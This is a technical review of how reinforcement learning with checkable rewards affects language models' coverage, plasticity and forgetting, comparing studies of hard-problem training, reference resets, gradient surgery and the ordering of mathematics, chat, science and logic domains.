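Averaged over the three tests, coverage was 72.3% before training, 72.5% after hard problems, 70.0% after all problems and 69.3% after easy ones. These results are stronger evidence that easy problems reduce coverage than that hard ones expand it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the gain on MATH-500 equals one problem out of 500. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, lost coverage on two of the three tests even with hard problems only, falling from 61.0% to 57.8% on OlympiadBench. Training on all problems lowered its OlympiadBench coverage much further, to 50.4%.

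When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell. Average accuracy on MATH-500 also fell as the model forgot easier problems. But Pass@128 kept rising on problems the original model had never solved. Chance explains some of this rise, because a problem with a 0.5% success rate goes unsolved in 128 attempts about half the time and may well be solved in the next 128. However, training on all problems did not produce the same gains, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

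The model stopped solving some easy problems because of catastrophic forgetting, not plasticity loss. It was still learning, and the first-order approximation had begun to break down, which indicates that it was leaving the lazy regime. Nguyen and colleagues use forgetting to explain why reports about long runs conflict. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so new skills raise its coverage. On mathematics, where it already solves most problems, forgetting can lower coverage more than new skills raise it.

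### Rigid weights or a weak signal

GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so progress on hard problems can be slow even if the network hasn't lost plasticity. Nguyen and colleagues found smaller gradients on hard problems, but a weak reward signal would produce these even in a fully plastic network.

The changes may also be small because the model needed little change. A model that already solves a problem one time in five can improve a lot just by using the successful method more often. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most, by over 22 points of Pass@128 on the longest problems, when pretraining had included a few moderately hard problems. It added little when pretraining had covered them well, presumably because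 the model had less left to learn.

The reward signal itself may keep training on a simple path. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training, where an R² of 1 means a perfect fit. R² clustered near 0.8 in reward training, compared with about 0.4 in SFT. It stayed above 0.7 when they raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced the optimiser or skipped SFT beforehand. Adding noise to SFT raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. They conclude that noisy rewards drown out rare patterns, so training keeps reinforcing the most frequent ones.

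Steady weight movement doesn't necessarily keep the model in the lazy regime, because a long enough straight path will leave it. Wang and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes lazy training, so it can't explain why training is lazy. But their noise experiment shows that the training signal can produce a predictable path, so such a path isn't necessarily a sign of damaged weights.

Varying the amount of pretraining tests more directly whether pretraining makes models rigid. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that chess-playing models pretrained on more data improved faster during reinforcement learning, and that starting reinforcement learning too early brought only limited gains. If pretraining made models rigid, more of it should have reduced the gains from reinforcement learning.

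In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on checkpoints before 10 billion tokens did not improve. Checkpoints with better coverage before GRPO generally had better coverage after it. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to pretraining made the gains from GRPO on the harder MATH problems much larger, but using a model four times the size did not.

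Bansal and colleagues also suggest a different cause of lost coverage, which is SFT before reinforcement learning. When they ran GRPO after SFT, Pass@1 rose and Pass@32 fell, but running GRPO directly on a pretrained checkpoint raised both. Nguyen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models, so their language-model results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. But SFT is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* also reports lost coverage in Qwen2.5-Math base models, measured over more attempts.

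To settle whether pretraining causes rigidity, researchers could take two checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining but the same initial success rate on a new task. They would train both on the same correct solutions for the same number of updates, so differences in exploration or initial success rate could not explain a gap in learning speed. If the longer-pretrained model learned more slowly, it would have lost plasticity. If the two models learned at different speeds only under GRPO, the likely cause would be the answers they sampled. Bansal and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but their later checkpoints were already better at mathematics.

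### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* offers an explanation that needs no loss of plasticity. In reward training, the model learns from answers sampled from its current policy, so likely answers get more updates. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable logit per answer, the expected push on each logit is:

push = probability × (reward − average reward)

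Suppose a model uses one correct method 30% of the time, another correct method 3% of the time and a wrong method otherwise. If correct methods earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.33. The first method gets a push of 0.30 × (1 − 0.33) = 0.20, and the second gets only 0.02. Once training has raised their probabilities to 90% and 5%, the pushes are 0.045 and 0.0025. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rarer correct method now becomes less likely as the common one becomes more likely, even though both earn full reward. Plasticity loss can't cause this, since the policy in this example has no features that could become rigid.

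The effect carries over to other problems handled by the same network. The study trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy kept improving, but its Pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 steps. It could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so the model gradually stopped writing code. On the Minerva test, where code had initially worked better, Pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%, while Pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 24.0%.

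The researchers tracked the damage by storing answers from the original model and measuring how training changed their probability. Correct stored answers became less likely. When their probability fell more between two checkpoints, Pass@128 also fell more. This fits the winner-take-all effect that Schaul and colleagues derived for two tasks, but the correlation doesn't prove that the effect caused the losses.

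The usual safeguards did little to prevent this. Clipping limits probability changes only for answers in the current batch. The standard KL penalty weights each answer by its probability under the new policy, so it barely changes when an answer disappears. Suppose the probability of using a method falls from 5% to 0.1%. The method's contribution to the penalty is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) = −0.004. Weighting by the original model's probabilities would make the contribution 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) = 0.196.

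The proposed remedy, SELF, uses this second kind of penalty. It also trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

| Training | MATH-500, Pass@1 | MATH-500, Pass@256 | Minerva, Pass@1 | Minerva, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 80.4% | 92.8% | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| SELF | 79.8% | 97.8% | 30.4% | 71.7% |

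SELF kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy here and improved coverage, but the smaller Qwen model trained with it still scored about two points below the original model in Pass@256 on Minerva. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, it's unclear from these scores how much each contributed.

### Resetting the reference policy

The standard KL penalty can also hold back a long run, because it grows as the model improves and moves away from the fixed reference policy. Researchers at NVIDIA dealt with this in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's stored averages. They did so when validation scores fell, progress levelled off or the divergence from the reference jumped.

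The training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often did not use.

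These gains don't measure the effect of the resets alone, because the researchers also changed the data, rewards, number of sampled answers and maximum answer length between runs. The first reset gives the clearest evidence. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its programming score dropped sharply. When they reset the reference and optimiser and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. This comparison still changes the reference and optimiser together, and it measures accuracy rather than coverage.

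### Why small steps can preserve coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain how reference resets could protect coverage. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy for a given reference is:

new probability ∝ reference probability × e^(η × reward)

A smaller η means a stronger penalty. Suppose η = 1, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference is right 10% of the time. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e (about 2.72), which raises the success rate to 23%. With a fixed reference, the success rate should go no higher. If the reference is reset each time the model reaches the ideal policy, the success rate climbs to 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94%. Two correct answers with the same reward keep the same relative probability throughout, so the common one doesn't displace the rare one.

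A single run with η = 5 has the same ideal endpoint of 94%, but the weak penalty lets training take a bad route there. For example, suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a slightly worse answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many answers that earn nothing. Under the push formula, the second answer gains probability so quickly that the best one becomes less likely, even as the average reward rises. The model may then take a long time to sample the best answer often enough to learn it.

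Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove that it can happen to REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, even with exact gradients, a good starting model and a KL penalty towards that model. In their example, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. With a strong penalty and regular resets, it grows only about as fast as 1/ε³. They also prove that if each round gets close enough to its ideal policy, then on most prompts the model keeps producing the best answers at least half as often as the original did.

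The theory fits graded rewards better than right-or-wrong ones. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the average reward on a prompt is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Coverage can then collapse only through interference between prompts. NVIDIA used graded rewards for programming, puzzles and instruction following, but its penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001 that corresponds roughly to η = 10,000. The theory relies on values around 1 for rewards of this size, so the proof doesn't directly explain why NVIDIA's resets helped.

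The full guarantees also assume that the model's features are frozen and that training changes only how the model weighs them. Because this assumption excludes any change in the network's ability to learn new features, the theory is about coverage, not plasticity.

### A reset that leaves the weights alone

The only immediate effects of a reference reset are that the KL penalty drops to zero and the optimiser loses its running averages. Unlike the resets for game and robot agents, it doesn't change the network's weights, so immediately afterwards the model gives the same answers as before, and any dead units or overgrown weights remain.

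If learning resumes after such a reset, the old penalty or the old averages had probably been slowing it down. Resetting each separately would show which. Clearing the averages alone made little difference to Nikishin and colleagues' agents, but a language model may behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so an outdated reference can't explain their model's slow progress on hard problems.

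## Rewarding one domain and then another

The most direct test of order trains a language model on one kind of rewarded task, then another, and compares it with models trained on each kind alone. Two studies from February 2026 did this with GRPO. If A comes first and B second, two subtractions separate the possible losses:

rigidity = score on B after training on A, then B − score on B after training on B only

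forgetting = score on A after training on A, then B − score on A after training on A only

A negative number means a loss in both cases. Rigidity, a term from Cai and colleagues, resembles plasticity loss because it compares the model with a baseline that never trained on A. It is broader, though, because a model can do worse than the baseline on B for reasons unrelated to its network's ability to learn.

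### Mathematics and chat

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on mathematics, where a program checks the answer, and two on chat, where a reward model scores the reply. They tried both orders and averaged the scores from three tests for each domain.

| Domain | Trained alone | Trained second | Rigidity | Trained first | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 47.9 | 38.3 | −9.6 | 41.0 | −6.9 |
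| Mathematics | 61.3 | 60.4 | −0.9 | 60.0 | −1.3 |

Chat performance suffers in both orders. If mathematics comes first, the model never learns chat as well as it could have, and if chat comes first, the model learns it and then loses part of it. Mathematics is hardly affected either way. Rigidity lowers the chat score more than forgetting does, so training on chat first is slightly better for this model, by 2.7 points in chat and 0.4 in mathematics.

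The 9.6-point gap averages very different results. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply, the model scored 35.4% after training on mathematics and then chat, compared with 57.2% after chat alone. Its score on WildBench, which rates conversations from −100 to 100, was 9 points lower with mathematics first. But its score on a creative writing test was 2.2 points higher. If training on mathematics had made the network generally worse at learning chat, it should have scored lower on that test too.

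Doubling the mathematics training didn't widen the gap either. After four epochs of mathematics and two of chat, the chat average was 39.3, a point higher than with two epochs of mathematics. If mathematics training steadily reduced the network's ability to learn, more of it should have lowered the chat average further. Longer mathematics training did increase forgetting. A model with four epochs of chat lost 3.5 points of its chat score after two epochs of mathematics and 10.4 after four.

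The rigidity did not appear in a second model either. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.0 in chat when it trained on mathematics before chat. A chat-only Llama model from earlier work, which Cai and colleagues treat as equivalent to their own chat-only training, averaged 29.2. Forgetting was much worse in Llama than in Qwen, and training on mathematics after chat left Llama's chat average at −0.1. As a result, mathematics first scored higher over all the tests for Llama, by 27.9 to 21.5, whereas chat first scored higher for Qwen, by 42.0 to 39.7. The tables don't report variation across training runs, so it's hard to say how much of this would replicate.

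### The entropy explanation

Cai and colleagues attribute rigidity to low entropy. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and rewarding it concentrates the model's probability on a few ways of responding. Chat has many good replies, and finding the better ones requires variety. A model trained on mathematics first has low entropy and samples chat replies that are too alike, so it explores little and improves slowly. Training on chat first leaves the entropy higher, and the model can still narrow its answers when it is later trained on mathematics. This would explain why rigidity affects chat and not mathematics.

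This differs from the stall that Aphale and Liu described, because chat rewards are graded and so rarely identical. Two varied replies might score 2 and 4, and two nearly identical ones 2.99 and 3.01. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of −1 and +1, but if the reward model's scores are accurate only to within 0.1, the ranking of the second pair is close to random. Low entropy would then make chat training noisy instead of stopping it.

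The account is plausible but rests on a correlation, since mathematics training changes much else along with entropy. The results on creative writing and with four epochs of mathematics also fit it poorly. A separate experiment suggests that a low-entropy start need not matter. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, Shen (2026) prepared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, then trained each with GRPO on geometry problems. One version learned from the probabilities a larger model assigned to the smaller model's answers, and it began GRPO with an entropy of 0.10 to 0.16. The other two imitated the larger model's correct answers and stayed between 0.015 and 0.04. All three scored between 53% and 54% after GRPO. The high-entropy version led by 2 to 5 points on pass@16 before GRPO, but the three were within 1.1 points of one another afterwards.

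Shen's experiment covers one task with little room for improvement and doesn't repeat any training runs. It also doesn't test a switch between domains, where a lack of variety should do the most harm. Still, it shows that a model can start with several times less entropy than another and reach the same result.

### Conflicting gradients in mixed training

Training Qwen on a plain mix of the two domains, instead of one after the other, gave average scores of 58.9 in mathematics and 38.0 in chat, about the same chat score as with mathematics first. Even a model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat did worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. Cai and colleagues attribute this to frequent conflicts between the two domains' gradients.

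Their remedy builds on gradient surgery, an older method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the dot product of the gradients for tasks A and B is negative, it changes A's gradient as follows:

new gradient of A = gradient of A − (A · B / length of B squared) × gradient of B

Suppose the mathematics gradient is (1, 1) and the chat gradient is (−2, 0), so their dot product is −2. Their sum, (−1, 1), is at right angles to the mathematics gradient, so to a first approximation the update leaves mathematics performance unchanged. Gradient surgery changes the mathematics gradient to (0, 1) and the chat gradient to (−1, 1). The new sum, (−1, 2), has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so the update improves both tasks.

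Modular gradient surgery applies this test separately to each part of the network, such as one layer's attention block. Suppose the dot products in three modules are +5, +1 and −4. The total is +2, so surgery on the whole gradient would not correct the conflict in the third module. If the total were negative, it would alter all three modules, including the two without a conflict. Modular surgery would alter only the third module in either case.

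With modular surgery, Qwen averaged 60.0 in mathematics and 50.6 in chat, which is better than the chat-only model. Its average over all tests rose from 40.4 with plain mixing to 44.9, and Llama's rose from 25.9 to 30.2. Surgery on the whole gradient had already reached 44.2 and 30.1, so the modular version added only 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, the advantage over plain mixing was 5.3 points for Llama but only 0.4 for Qwen. The method added under three minutes of computation to a run of about 30 hours, but it has to hold a separate gradient for each domain in memory.

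Gradient surgery needs gradients from both domains at the same time, so it can't help once training on the earlier domain has finished. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that conflicting gradients cause plasticity loss.

### Four reasoning domains

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems with checkable answers from each domain. The science problems were multiple-choice, the logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The researchers then trained models on pairs of domains in both orders. The table gives the change in percentage points from training on each domain alone, for the pairs with the largest effects and their reversals.

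| Order | Forgetting of the earlier domain | Rigidity in the later domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → science | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Science → mathematics | −12.9 | −5.0 |
| Logic → science | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Science → logic | −0.8 | −7.6 |
| Mathematics → puzzles | −4.0 | −1.7 |
| Puzzles → mathematics | −0.5 | −3.1 |

Science before mathematics is the worst of these orders because it causes both forgetting and rigidity. The model loses a third of its science accuracy and also ends up worse at mathematics. In the opposite order, both scores are slightly higher than with single-domain training. Science and logic interfere in either order, causing forgetting when logic comes first and rigidity when it comes second.

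Training on one domain doesn't generally harm later learning in another. Of the 12 possible pairs, five show a gain in the later domain and seven a loss, and the average change is about −1.2 points. Only training on science before mathematics or logic lowers the later domain's score by 5 points or more. If the network lost plasticity with every rewarded task, the results would be more even across pairs.

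The interference is surprising because training on science alone raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 41.8% to 62.6% in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A model that then trains on mathematics finishes 5 points behind, even though it should have had a head start. Training can evidently improve performance on a task immediately without helping the model learn that task later.

### When the last domain falls short

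With three domains, the differences between orders are larger:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Training on logic, then mathematics, then science comes close to matching three separate models. It loses 0.8 points in logic, which came first, through forgetting, and 1.6 points in science, which came last, through rigidity. The reverse order loses 11.3 points in science, which came first, through forgetting. It also loses 4.6 points in mathematics, which could come from either cause because mathematics was in the middle. Most of that loss was probably there before logic training began, since mathematics also finished 5 points short when it followed science and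 nothing came after it.

The model that trained on logic last scored 63.8% on logic, while the logic-only model scored 88.1% with the same logic training. Forgetting can't explain the 24.3-point gap, because the first model had no training after logic.

It is tempting to conclude that two earlier domains had damaged the network. Yang and colleagues also trained models with puzzles in last place, which provides a useful comparison:

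| Training before the last domain | Logic last | Puzzles last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 20.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.8% | 18.5% |
| Science | 80.5% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics → science | 75.9% | 17.1% |
| Science → mathematics | 63.8% | 20.2% |

After training on science and then mathematics, the model learned puzzles as well as a fresh copy did, but scored 24 points lower on logic. Puzzle scores are low throughout, so they have less room to fall, but a general loss of plasticity large enough to explain the logic gap should have lowered them at least slightly.

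The losses in the logic column don't look additive either. Training first on mathematics alone lowered the logic score by 0.3 points and on science alone by 7.6, but training on both lowered it by 12.2 points in one order and 24.3 in the other. By contrast, mathematics scored between 77.0% and 79.7% in the four sequences where it came third, always with science somewhere before it. Those scores are about the same as after science alone, so a second earlier domain made little difference.

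Yang and colleagues do not offer a mechanism, but they say the effects could come from the pretraining data, overlapping knowledge or the dynamics of GRPO. They trained without a KL penalty, which rules out another explanation, that an outdated reference policy held the model back.

### How far to trust the numbers

The listed settings include a single random seed, and the study reports no spread across runs. The length of training is also unclear, because the text lists 15 epochs and the printed configuration lists 6, which would be about 290 or 120 updates per domain. If training stopped early, any shortfall could be due simply to too little training.

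The logic baseline is a bigger worry. The logic-only model scored 97.7% in the training logs but 88.1% in the final comparison, while the mathematics score rose from 66.3% to 82.8%, so the two evaluations differ in some way. Scores within the final comparison should still be comparable with one another, but the 9.6-point difference between the two logic baselines is larger than the 7.6-point effect of science on logic. With 700 test questions, the choice of questions adds an error of only about 2 points to the measured effect. The variation between training runs could be much larger, and nobody has measured it here. The 24-point shortfall is harder to dismiss, though it also comes from a single run.

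### No agreed order

Mathematics is the only domain the two studies share. It did better when trained second if paired with chat on Qwen, and better when trained first if paired with science. These results are compatible because the partner differs, but they show that no one position is best for mathematics in every pairing. Mixing the domains gave Yang and colleagues their best average but lowered Cai and colleagues' chat score by almost 10 points.

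Developers' recipes differ in how they order domains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) moves from general domains, such as human preferences and instruction following, to specialised ones, such as mathematics and code, which agrees with putting chat first. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a different order and concludes that the best one depends on the model's behaviour. Developers chose both orders mainly to limit forgetting, so the recipes provide little evidence about rigidity.

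In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more positive transfer between mathematics and science, also in Qwen3 models. They trained separate models on five domains, starting from instruction-tuned versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on mathematics raised a science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did, and training on science raised a mathematics score. They did not train on one domain after the other, so these results are evidence only about transfer, and the science-first runs show that a model can transfer well and still be rigid.

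A third sequential experiment showed almost no rigidity. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already reasoned at length and trained it on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They also trained a separate model on each domain.

| Domain | Trained alone | Right after its own stage | Rigidity | End of the sequence |
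|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 66.5 | −0.3 | 57.7 |
| Question answering | 63.3 | 62.3 | −1.0 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 86.2 | 86.5 | +0.3 | 86.5 |

Every later domain finished within about a point of its baseline. The mathematics score fell by 8.8 points through forgetting during the last two stages, but a short round of retraining on mathematics brought it back to 66.0 with little harm to the other domains. A network that relearns this quickly has kept much of its plasticity, at least for a skill it once had.

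Ding and colleagues trained each stage until it converged, while the other studies trained for a set number of epochs. This difference may matter a great deal, because if rigidity is mostly slow learning, the extra time would have removed it. But the model and the domains also differed, and these too were single runs.

Over the whole model, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero, even though later training on question answering lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points. The gradients conflicted only in some modules, so a developer who monitors a single cosine for the whole network could miss the conflict.

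### Output habits

A model can also carry over habits of format and length from an earlier domain. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correctness in the mathematics stage, the mathematics score rose, then dropped sharply during chat training. When they also required the model to put its reasoning and its response inside the right markers, the mathematics score kept rising through the chat stage. Some of these preliminary runs also differed in other settings, so the format rule may not account for the whole difference. A looser format rule in the mathematics stage led to a lower chat score later, and a penalty on overlong answers in that stage lowered it slightly.

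In a more extreme case from their three-domain sequences, Qwen's mathematics average ended at 0.9 after training on mathematics, chat and then instruction following, compared with 59.9 when chat came before mathematics. The model trained on mathematics first still averaged 35.3 on general knowledge and logic puzzles, higher than the model trained on chat first, so it had probably stopped giving its mathematical answers in a form the grader accepts. Instruction following reached 39.2 in one sequence and 26.2 in the other. Forgetting can't explain that gap either, because instruction following came last in both.

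Similar habits could explain the logic result. Science training rewarded the model for picking one option from a list, so lucky guesses were rewarded too. A model that learned to reason briefly and commit to an option might do badly on logic problems that require checking every islander in turn. This explanation is speculative, but it can't be distinguished from low entropy or damage to the network by final accuracy alone.

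### A test that would separate the causes

Neither February study shows that the network had become worse at learning. A cleaner experiment could follow the design in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026). Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a simple game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy earned rewards for a particular sequence of choices, while the other received the same rewards whatever it chose. Both then learned a new version of the game with different answer symbols.

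Schulz carried only the weights into the new task, giving each copy of the model an empty prompt and a fresh optimiser. He also standardised the scale of each hidden unit's incoming weights without changing the outputs. He measured each copy's improvement from its own starting score and calculated the expected reward from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers.

The copies whose choices had affected their rewards learned faster than their twins in all eight pairs, by 4.0 points on average. Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of meaningful rewards. The advantage remained in a second experiment where both copies trained on the same prepared answers. The game is tiny and the first stage lasted only 64 updates, but the results show that rewarded training can help a language model learn something else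 faster.

The same precautions could be applied to Yang and colleagues' worst case. The experiment would compare the base model with a copy that has trained on science and then mathematics, and have both learn logic. The researchers would then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the shortfall disappears |
|---|---|
| Raise the used copy's sampling temperature until its entropy matches the base model's | Low entropy |
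| First teach both copies the same answer format and length on unrelated questions | Output habits |
| Train both copies on the same stored logic solutions instead of their own answers | Poor training data from the model's own answers |
| Add fresh weights that leave the used copy's outputs unchanged | Loss of plasticity in the old weights |

The last change is the plasticity injection that Nikishin, Oh and colleagues used on Atari agents. Half the stored solutions would have to come from each copy, so that neither had the advantage of a familiar style.

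Measuring only improvement can make a model that had less left to learn appear to have suffered a severe loss of plasticity. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, code training had already raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6 before mathematics training began. The model then gained only 6.9 points, compared with 23.7 for the mathematics-only model, but both finished at about the same level. The test therefore needs to record the whole learning curve, from the starting score to the point where training stops helping. It also needs several runs of the logic-only baseline to measure how much its result varies between runs.

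## Choosing the order and mix of rewarded tasks

A developer with several tasks to reward has to choose an order or a mix, even though nobody can yet explain why training on science and then mathematics left a model so much worse at learning logic. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several methods for making this choice. Most of their experiments compare final scores, so a better result could come from less forgetting, more transfer between tasks, or better-preserved plasticity.

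### Changing tasks gradually

Experiments on plasticity loss usually switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether this abruptness causes some of the loss. They trained a four-layer network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, with new random labels for each task. When the tasks changed abruptly, the network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

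They then blended each set of labels into the next. Suppose a picture's label changes from 3 to 7. A quarter of the way through the change, the target is 55% on 3 and 5% on each of the other nine digits. Halfway through, it is 10% on every digit, and after three quarters it is 55% on 7. When the labels changed in a single jump, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. Two steps helped somewhat, and 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect.

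For tasks whose examples don't correspond one to one, Liu and Mou replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones. They tested this on a small transformer learning a series of letter ciphers. When the ciphers changed abruptly, its test score fell to 20% after 50 ciphers. Gradual replacement kept the score high and worked about as well as the best of the other remedies. Shrink-and-perturb also worked on this task, but ReDo and L2 penalties failed.

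Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them. Their proof assumes that the network starts near a minimum in a bowl-shaped region. Blended labels may also help by teaching the network to be less confident halfway through, much as shrinking its weights does. Gradual replacement has no such step and still worked, so reduced confidence can't be the whole explanation.

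Gradual replacement would be easy to copy in GRPO by moving from 100% algebra prompts to 90% algebra and 10% logic, and so on. But Liu and Mou tested it only in supervised learning. A gradual transition also passes through a mixture of tasks, and mixing mathematics with chat lowered the chat score in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

### Adjusting the mix during training

A developer who mixes domains also has to decide how often to sample each one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, let the training run decide. Their method, Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), draws each batch from a single domain and favours domains with a high score:

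score = 0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability

Learnability is the average absolute value of the GRPO advantages, rescaled for comparison across domains, so it is highest when about half the answers are correct. Transferability compares the recent direction of a domain's gradients with those of the other domains. It is close to 1 for the domain whose gradients currently align best with the rest and close to 0 for the one whose gradients align least. TAC uses gradients that training has already computed, so it adds less than 1% to the running time.

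Yang, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, logic, predicting what programs do, reading tables, and science. They compared TAC with random sampling, a schedule that puts mathematics first, and a schedule based on learnability alone. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Schedule | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
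|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| Random sampling | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Mathematics first | 32.0% | 29.7% |
| Learnability only | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| TAC | 33.9% | 31.3% |

TAC beat random sampling by 2.1 points on both models. For Qwen, about 40% of this gain came from one set of logic puzzles, where scores with random sampling varied widely between runs. Putting mathematics first made little difference, and mathematics was also one of the least transferable domains. Training on tables alone raised accuracy at predicting program behaviour by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics alone.

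Choosing tasks by learnability alone worked poorly. By about step 60, the schedule based on it drew half its batches from science, where the model got some answers right and others wrong. TAC also favoured science for a while, then moved towards tables as their gradients came to agree better with those of the other domains. TAC still scored higher than random sampling (32.7% against 30.8%) when mathematics and science had three times as many problems as tables and program prediction.

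Agreement between gradients doesn't guarantee that one update will leave another domain unharmed. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two domains' gradients in 16 small tests, then measured the damage from the next update. The gradients agreed in nine tests, but some of these still showed substantial damage. A better indicator was how much one update raised the probability of tokens that the previous update had made less likely. Its correlation with the damage was 0.40, though with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

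Lin and colleagues used this indicator to discourage such reversals while giving one domain extra weight at each step. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score was 5.7% higher, in relative terms, than with modular gradient surgery. TAC reduces noise by averaging gradient directions over several steps, but it does not measure whether an update damaged another domain. A developer using it should still test each domain separately during the run.

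### Protecting earlier skills in a sequence

Training in stages lets a developer choose a separate learning rate, answer length and reward for each domain, but later stages can erode earlier skills. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained models on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each. After each stage, their method records the main directions in which the weights have moved. In later stages, it multiplies the part of each update that continues an earlier movement by 1.2 and the part that reverses one by 0.2, and leaves the rest unchanged.

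Suppose an earlier stage increased the first of two weights and left the second unchanged. A later update of (−0.5, 0.3) would partly undo this, so the method reduces it to (−0.1, 0.3). It enlarges an update of (0.5, 0.3), which would increase the first weight further, to (0.6, 0.3). CARE-RL also includes a new reward model for chat, which writes a scoring scheme for each prompt before judging the replies.

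The results for Qwen3-4B allow a rough fresh-start comparison:

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 61.7 | 45.1 | 38.6 |
| Plain sequence, right after each stage | 62.3 | 43.4 | 38.6 |
| Plain sequence, at the end | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| CARE-RL, at the end | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Mathematics came third and showed no rigidity. Chat came second and fell 1.7 points short of chat-only training, but this may be due to the rewards, since the plain sequence did not use the new reward model. Adding that model without the protection raised the final chat score to 45.0, level with chat-only training. The clearest loss was in instruction following, where forgetting erased 1.9 of the 9.9 points gained.

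Chat training alone raised the base model's instruction-following score by 2 points, but chat training after the instruction-following stage lowered the score by 1.7 points. A developer therefore can't predict forgetting from how training the base model in one domain affects its performance in another.

Protecting earlier domains too strongly also limits the overall score, an example of the stability-plasticity dilemma. When Zhang and colleagues removed every part of an update that moved along earlier directions, the average drop in earlier domains fell from 1.5 points to 0.4, but the overall score rose only from 48.3 to 48.7. Their default settings allowed a drop of 0.7 and reached 50.7.

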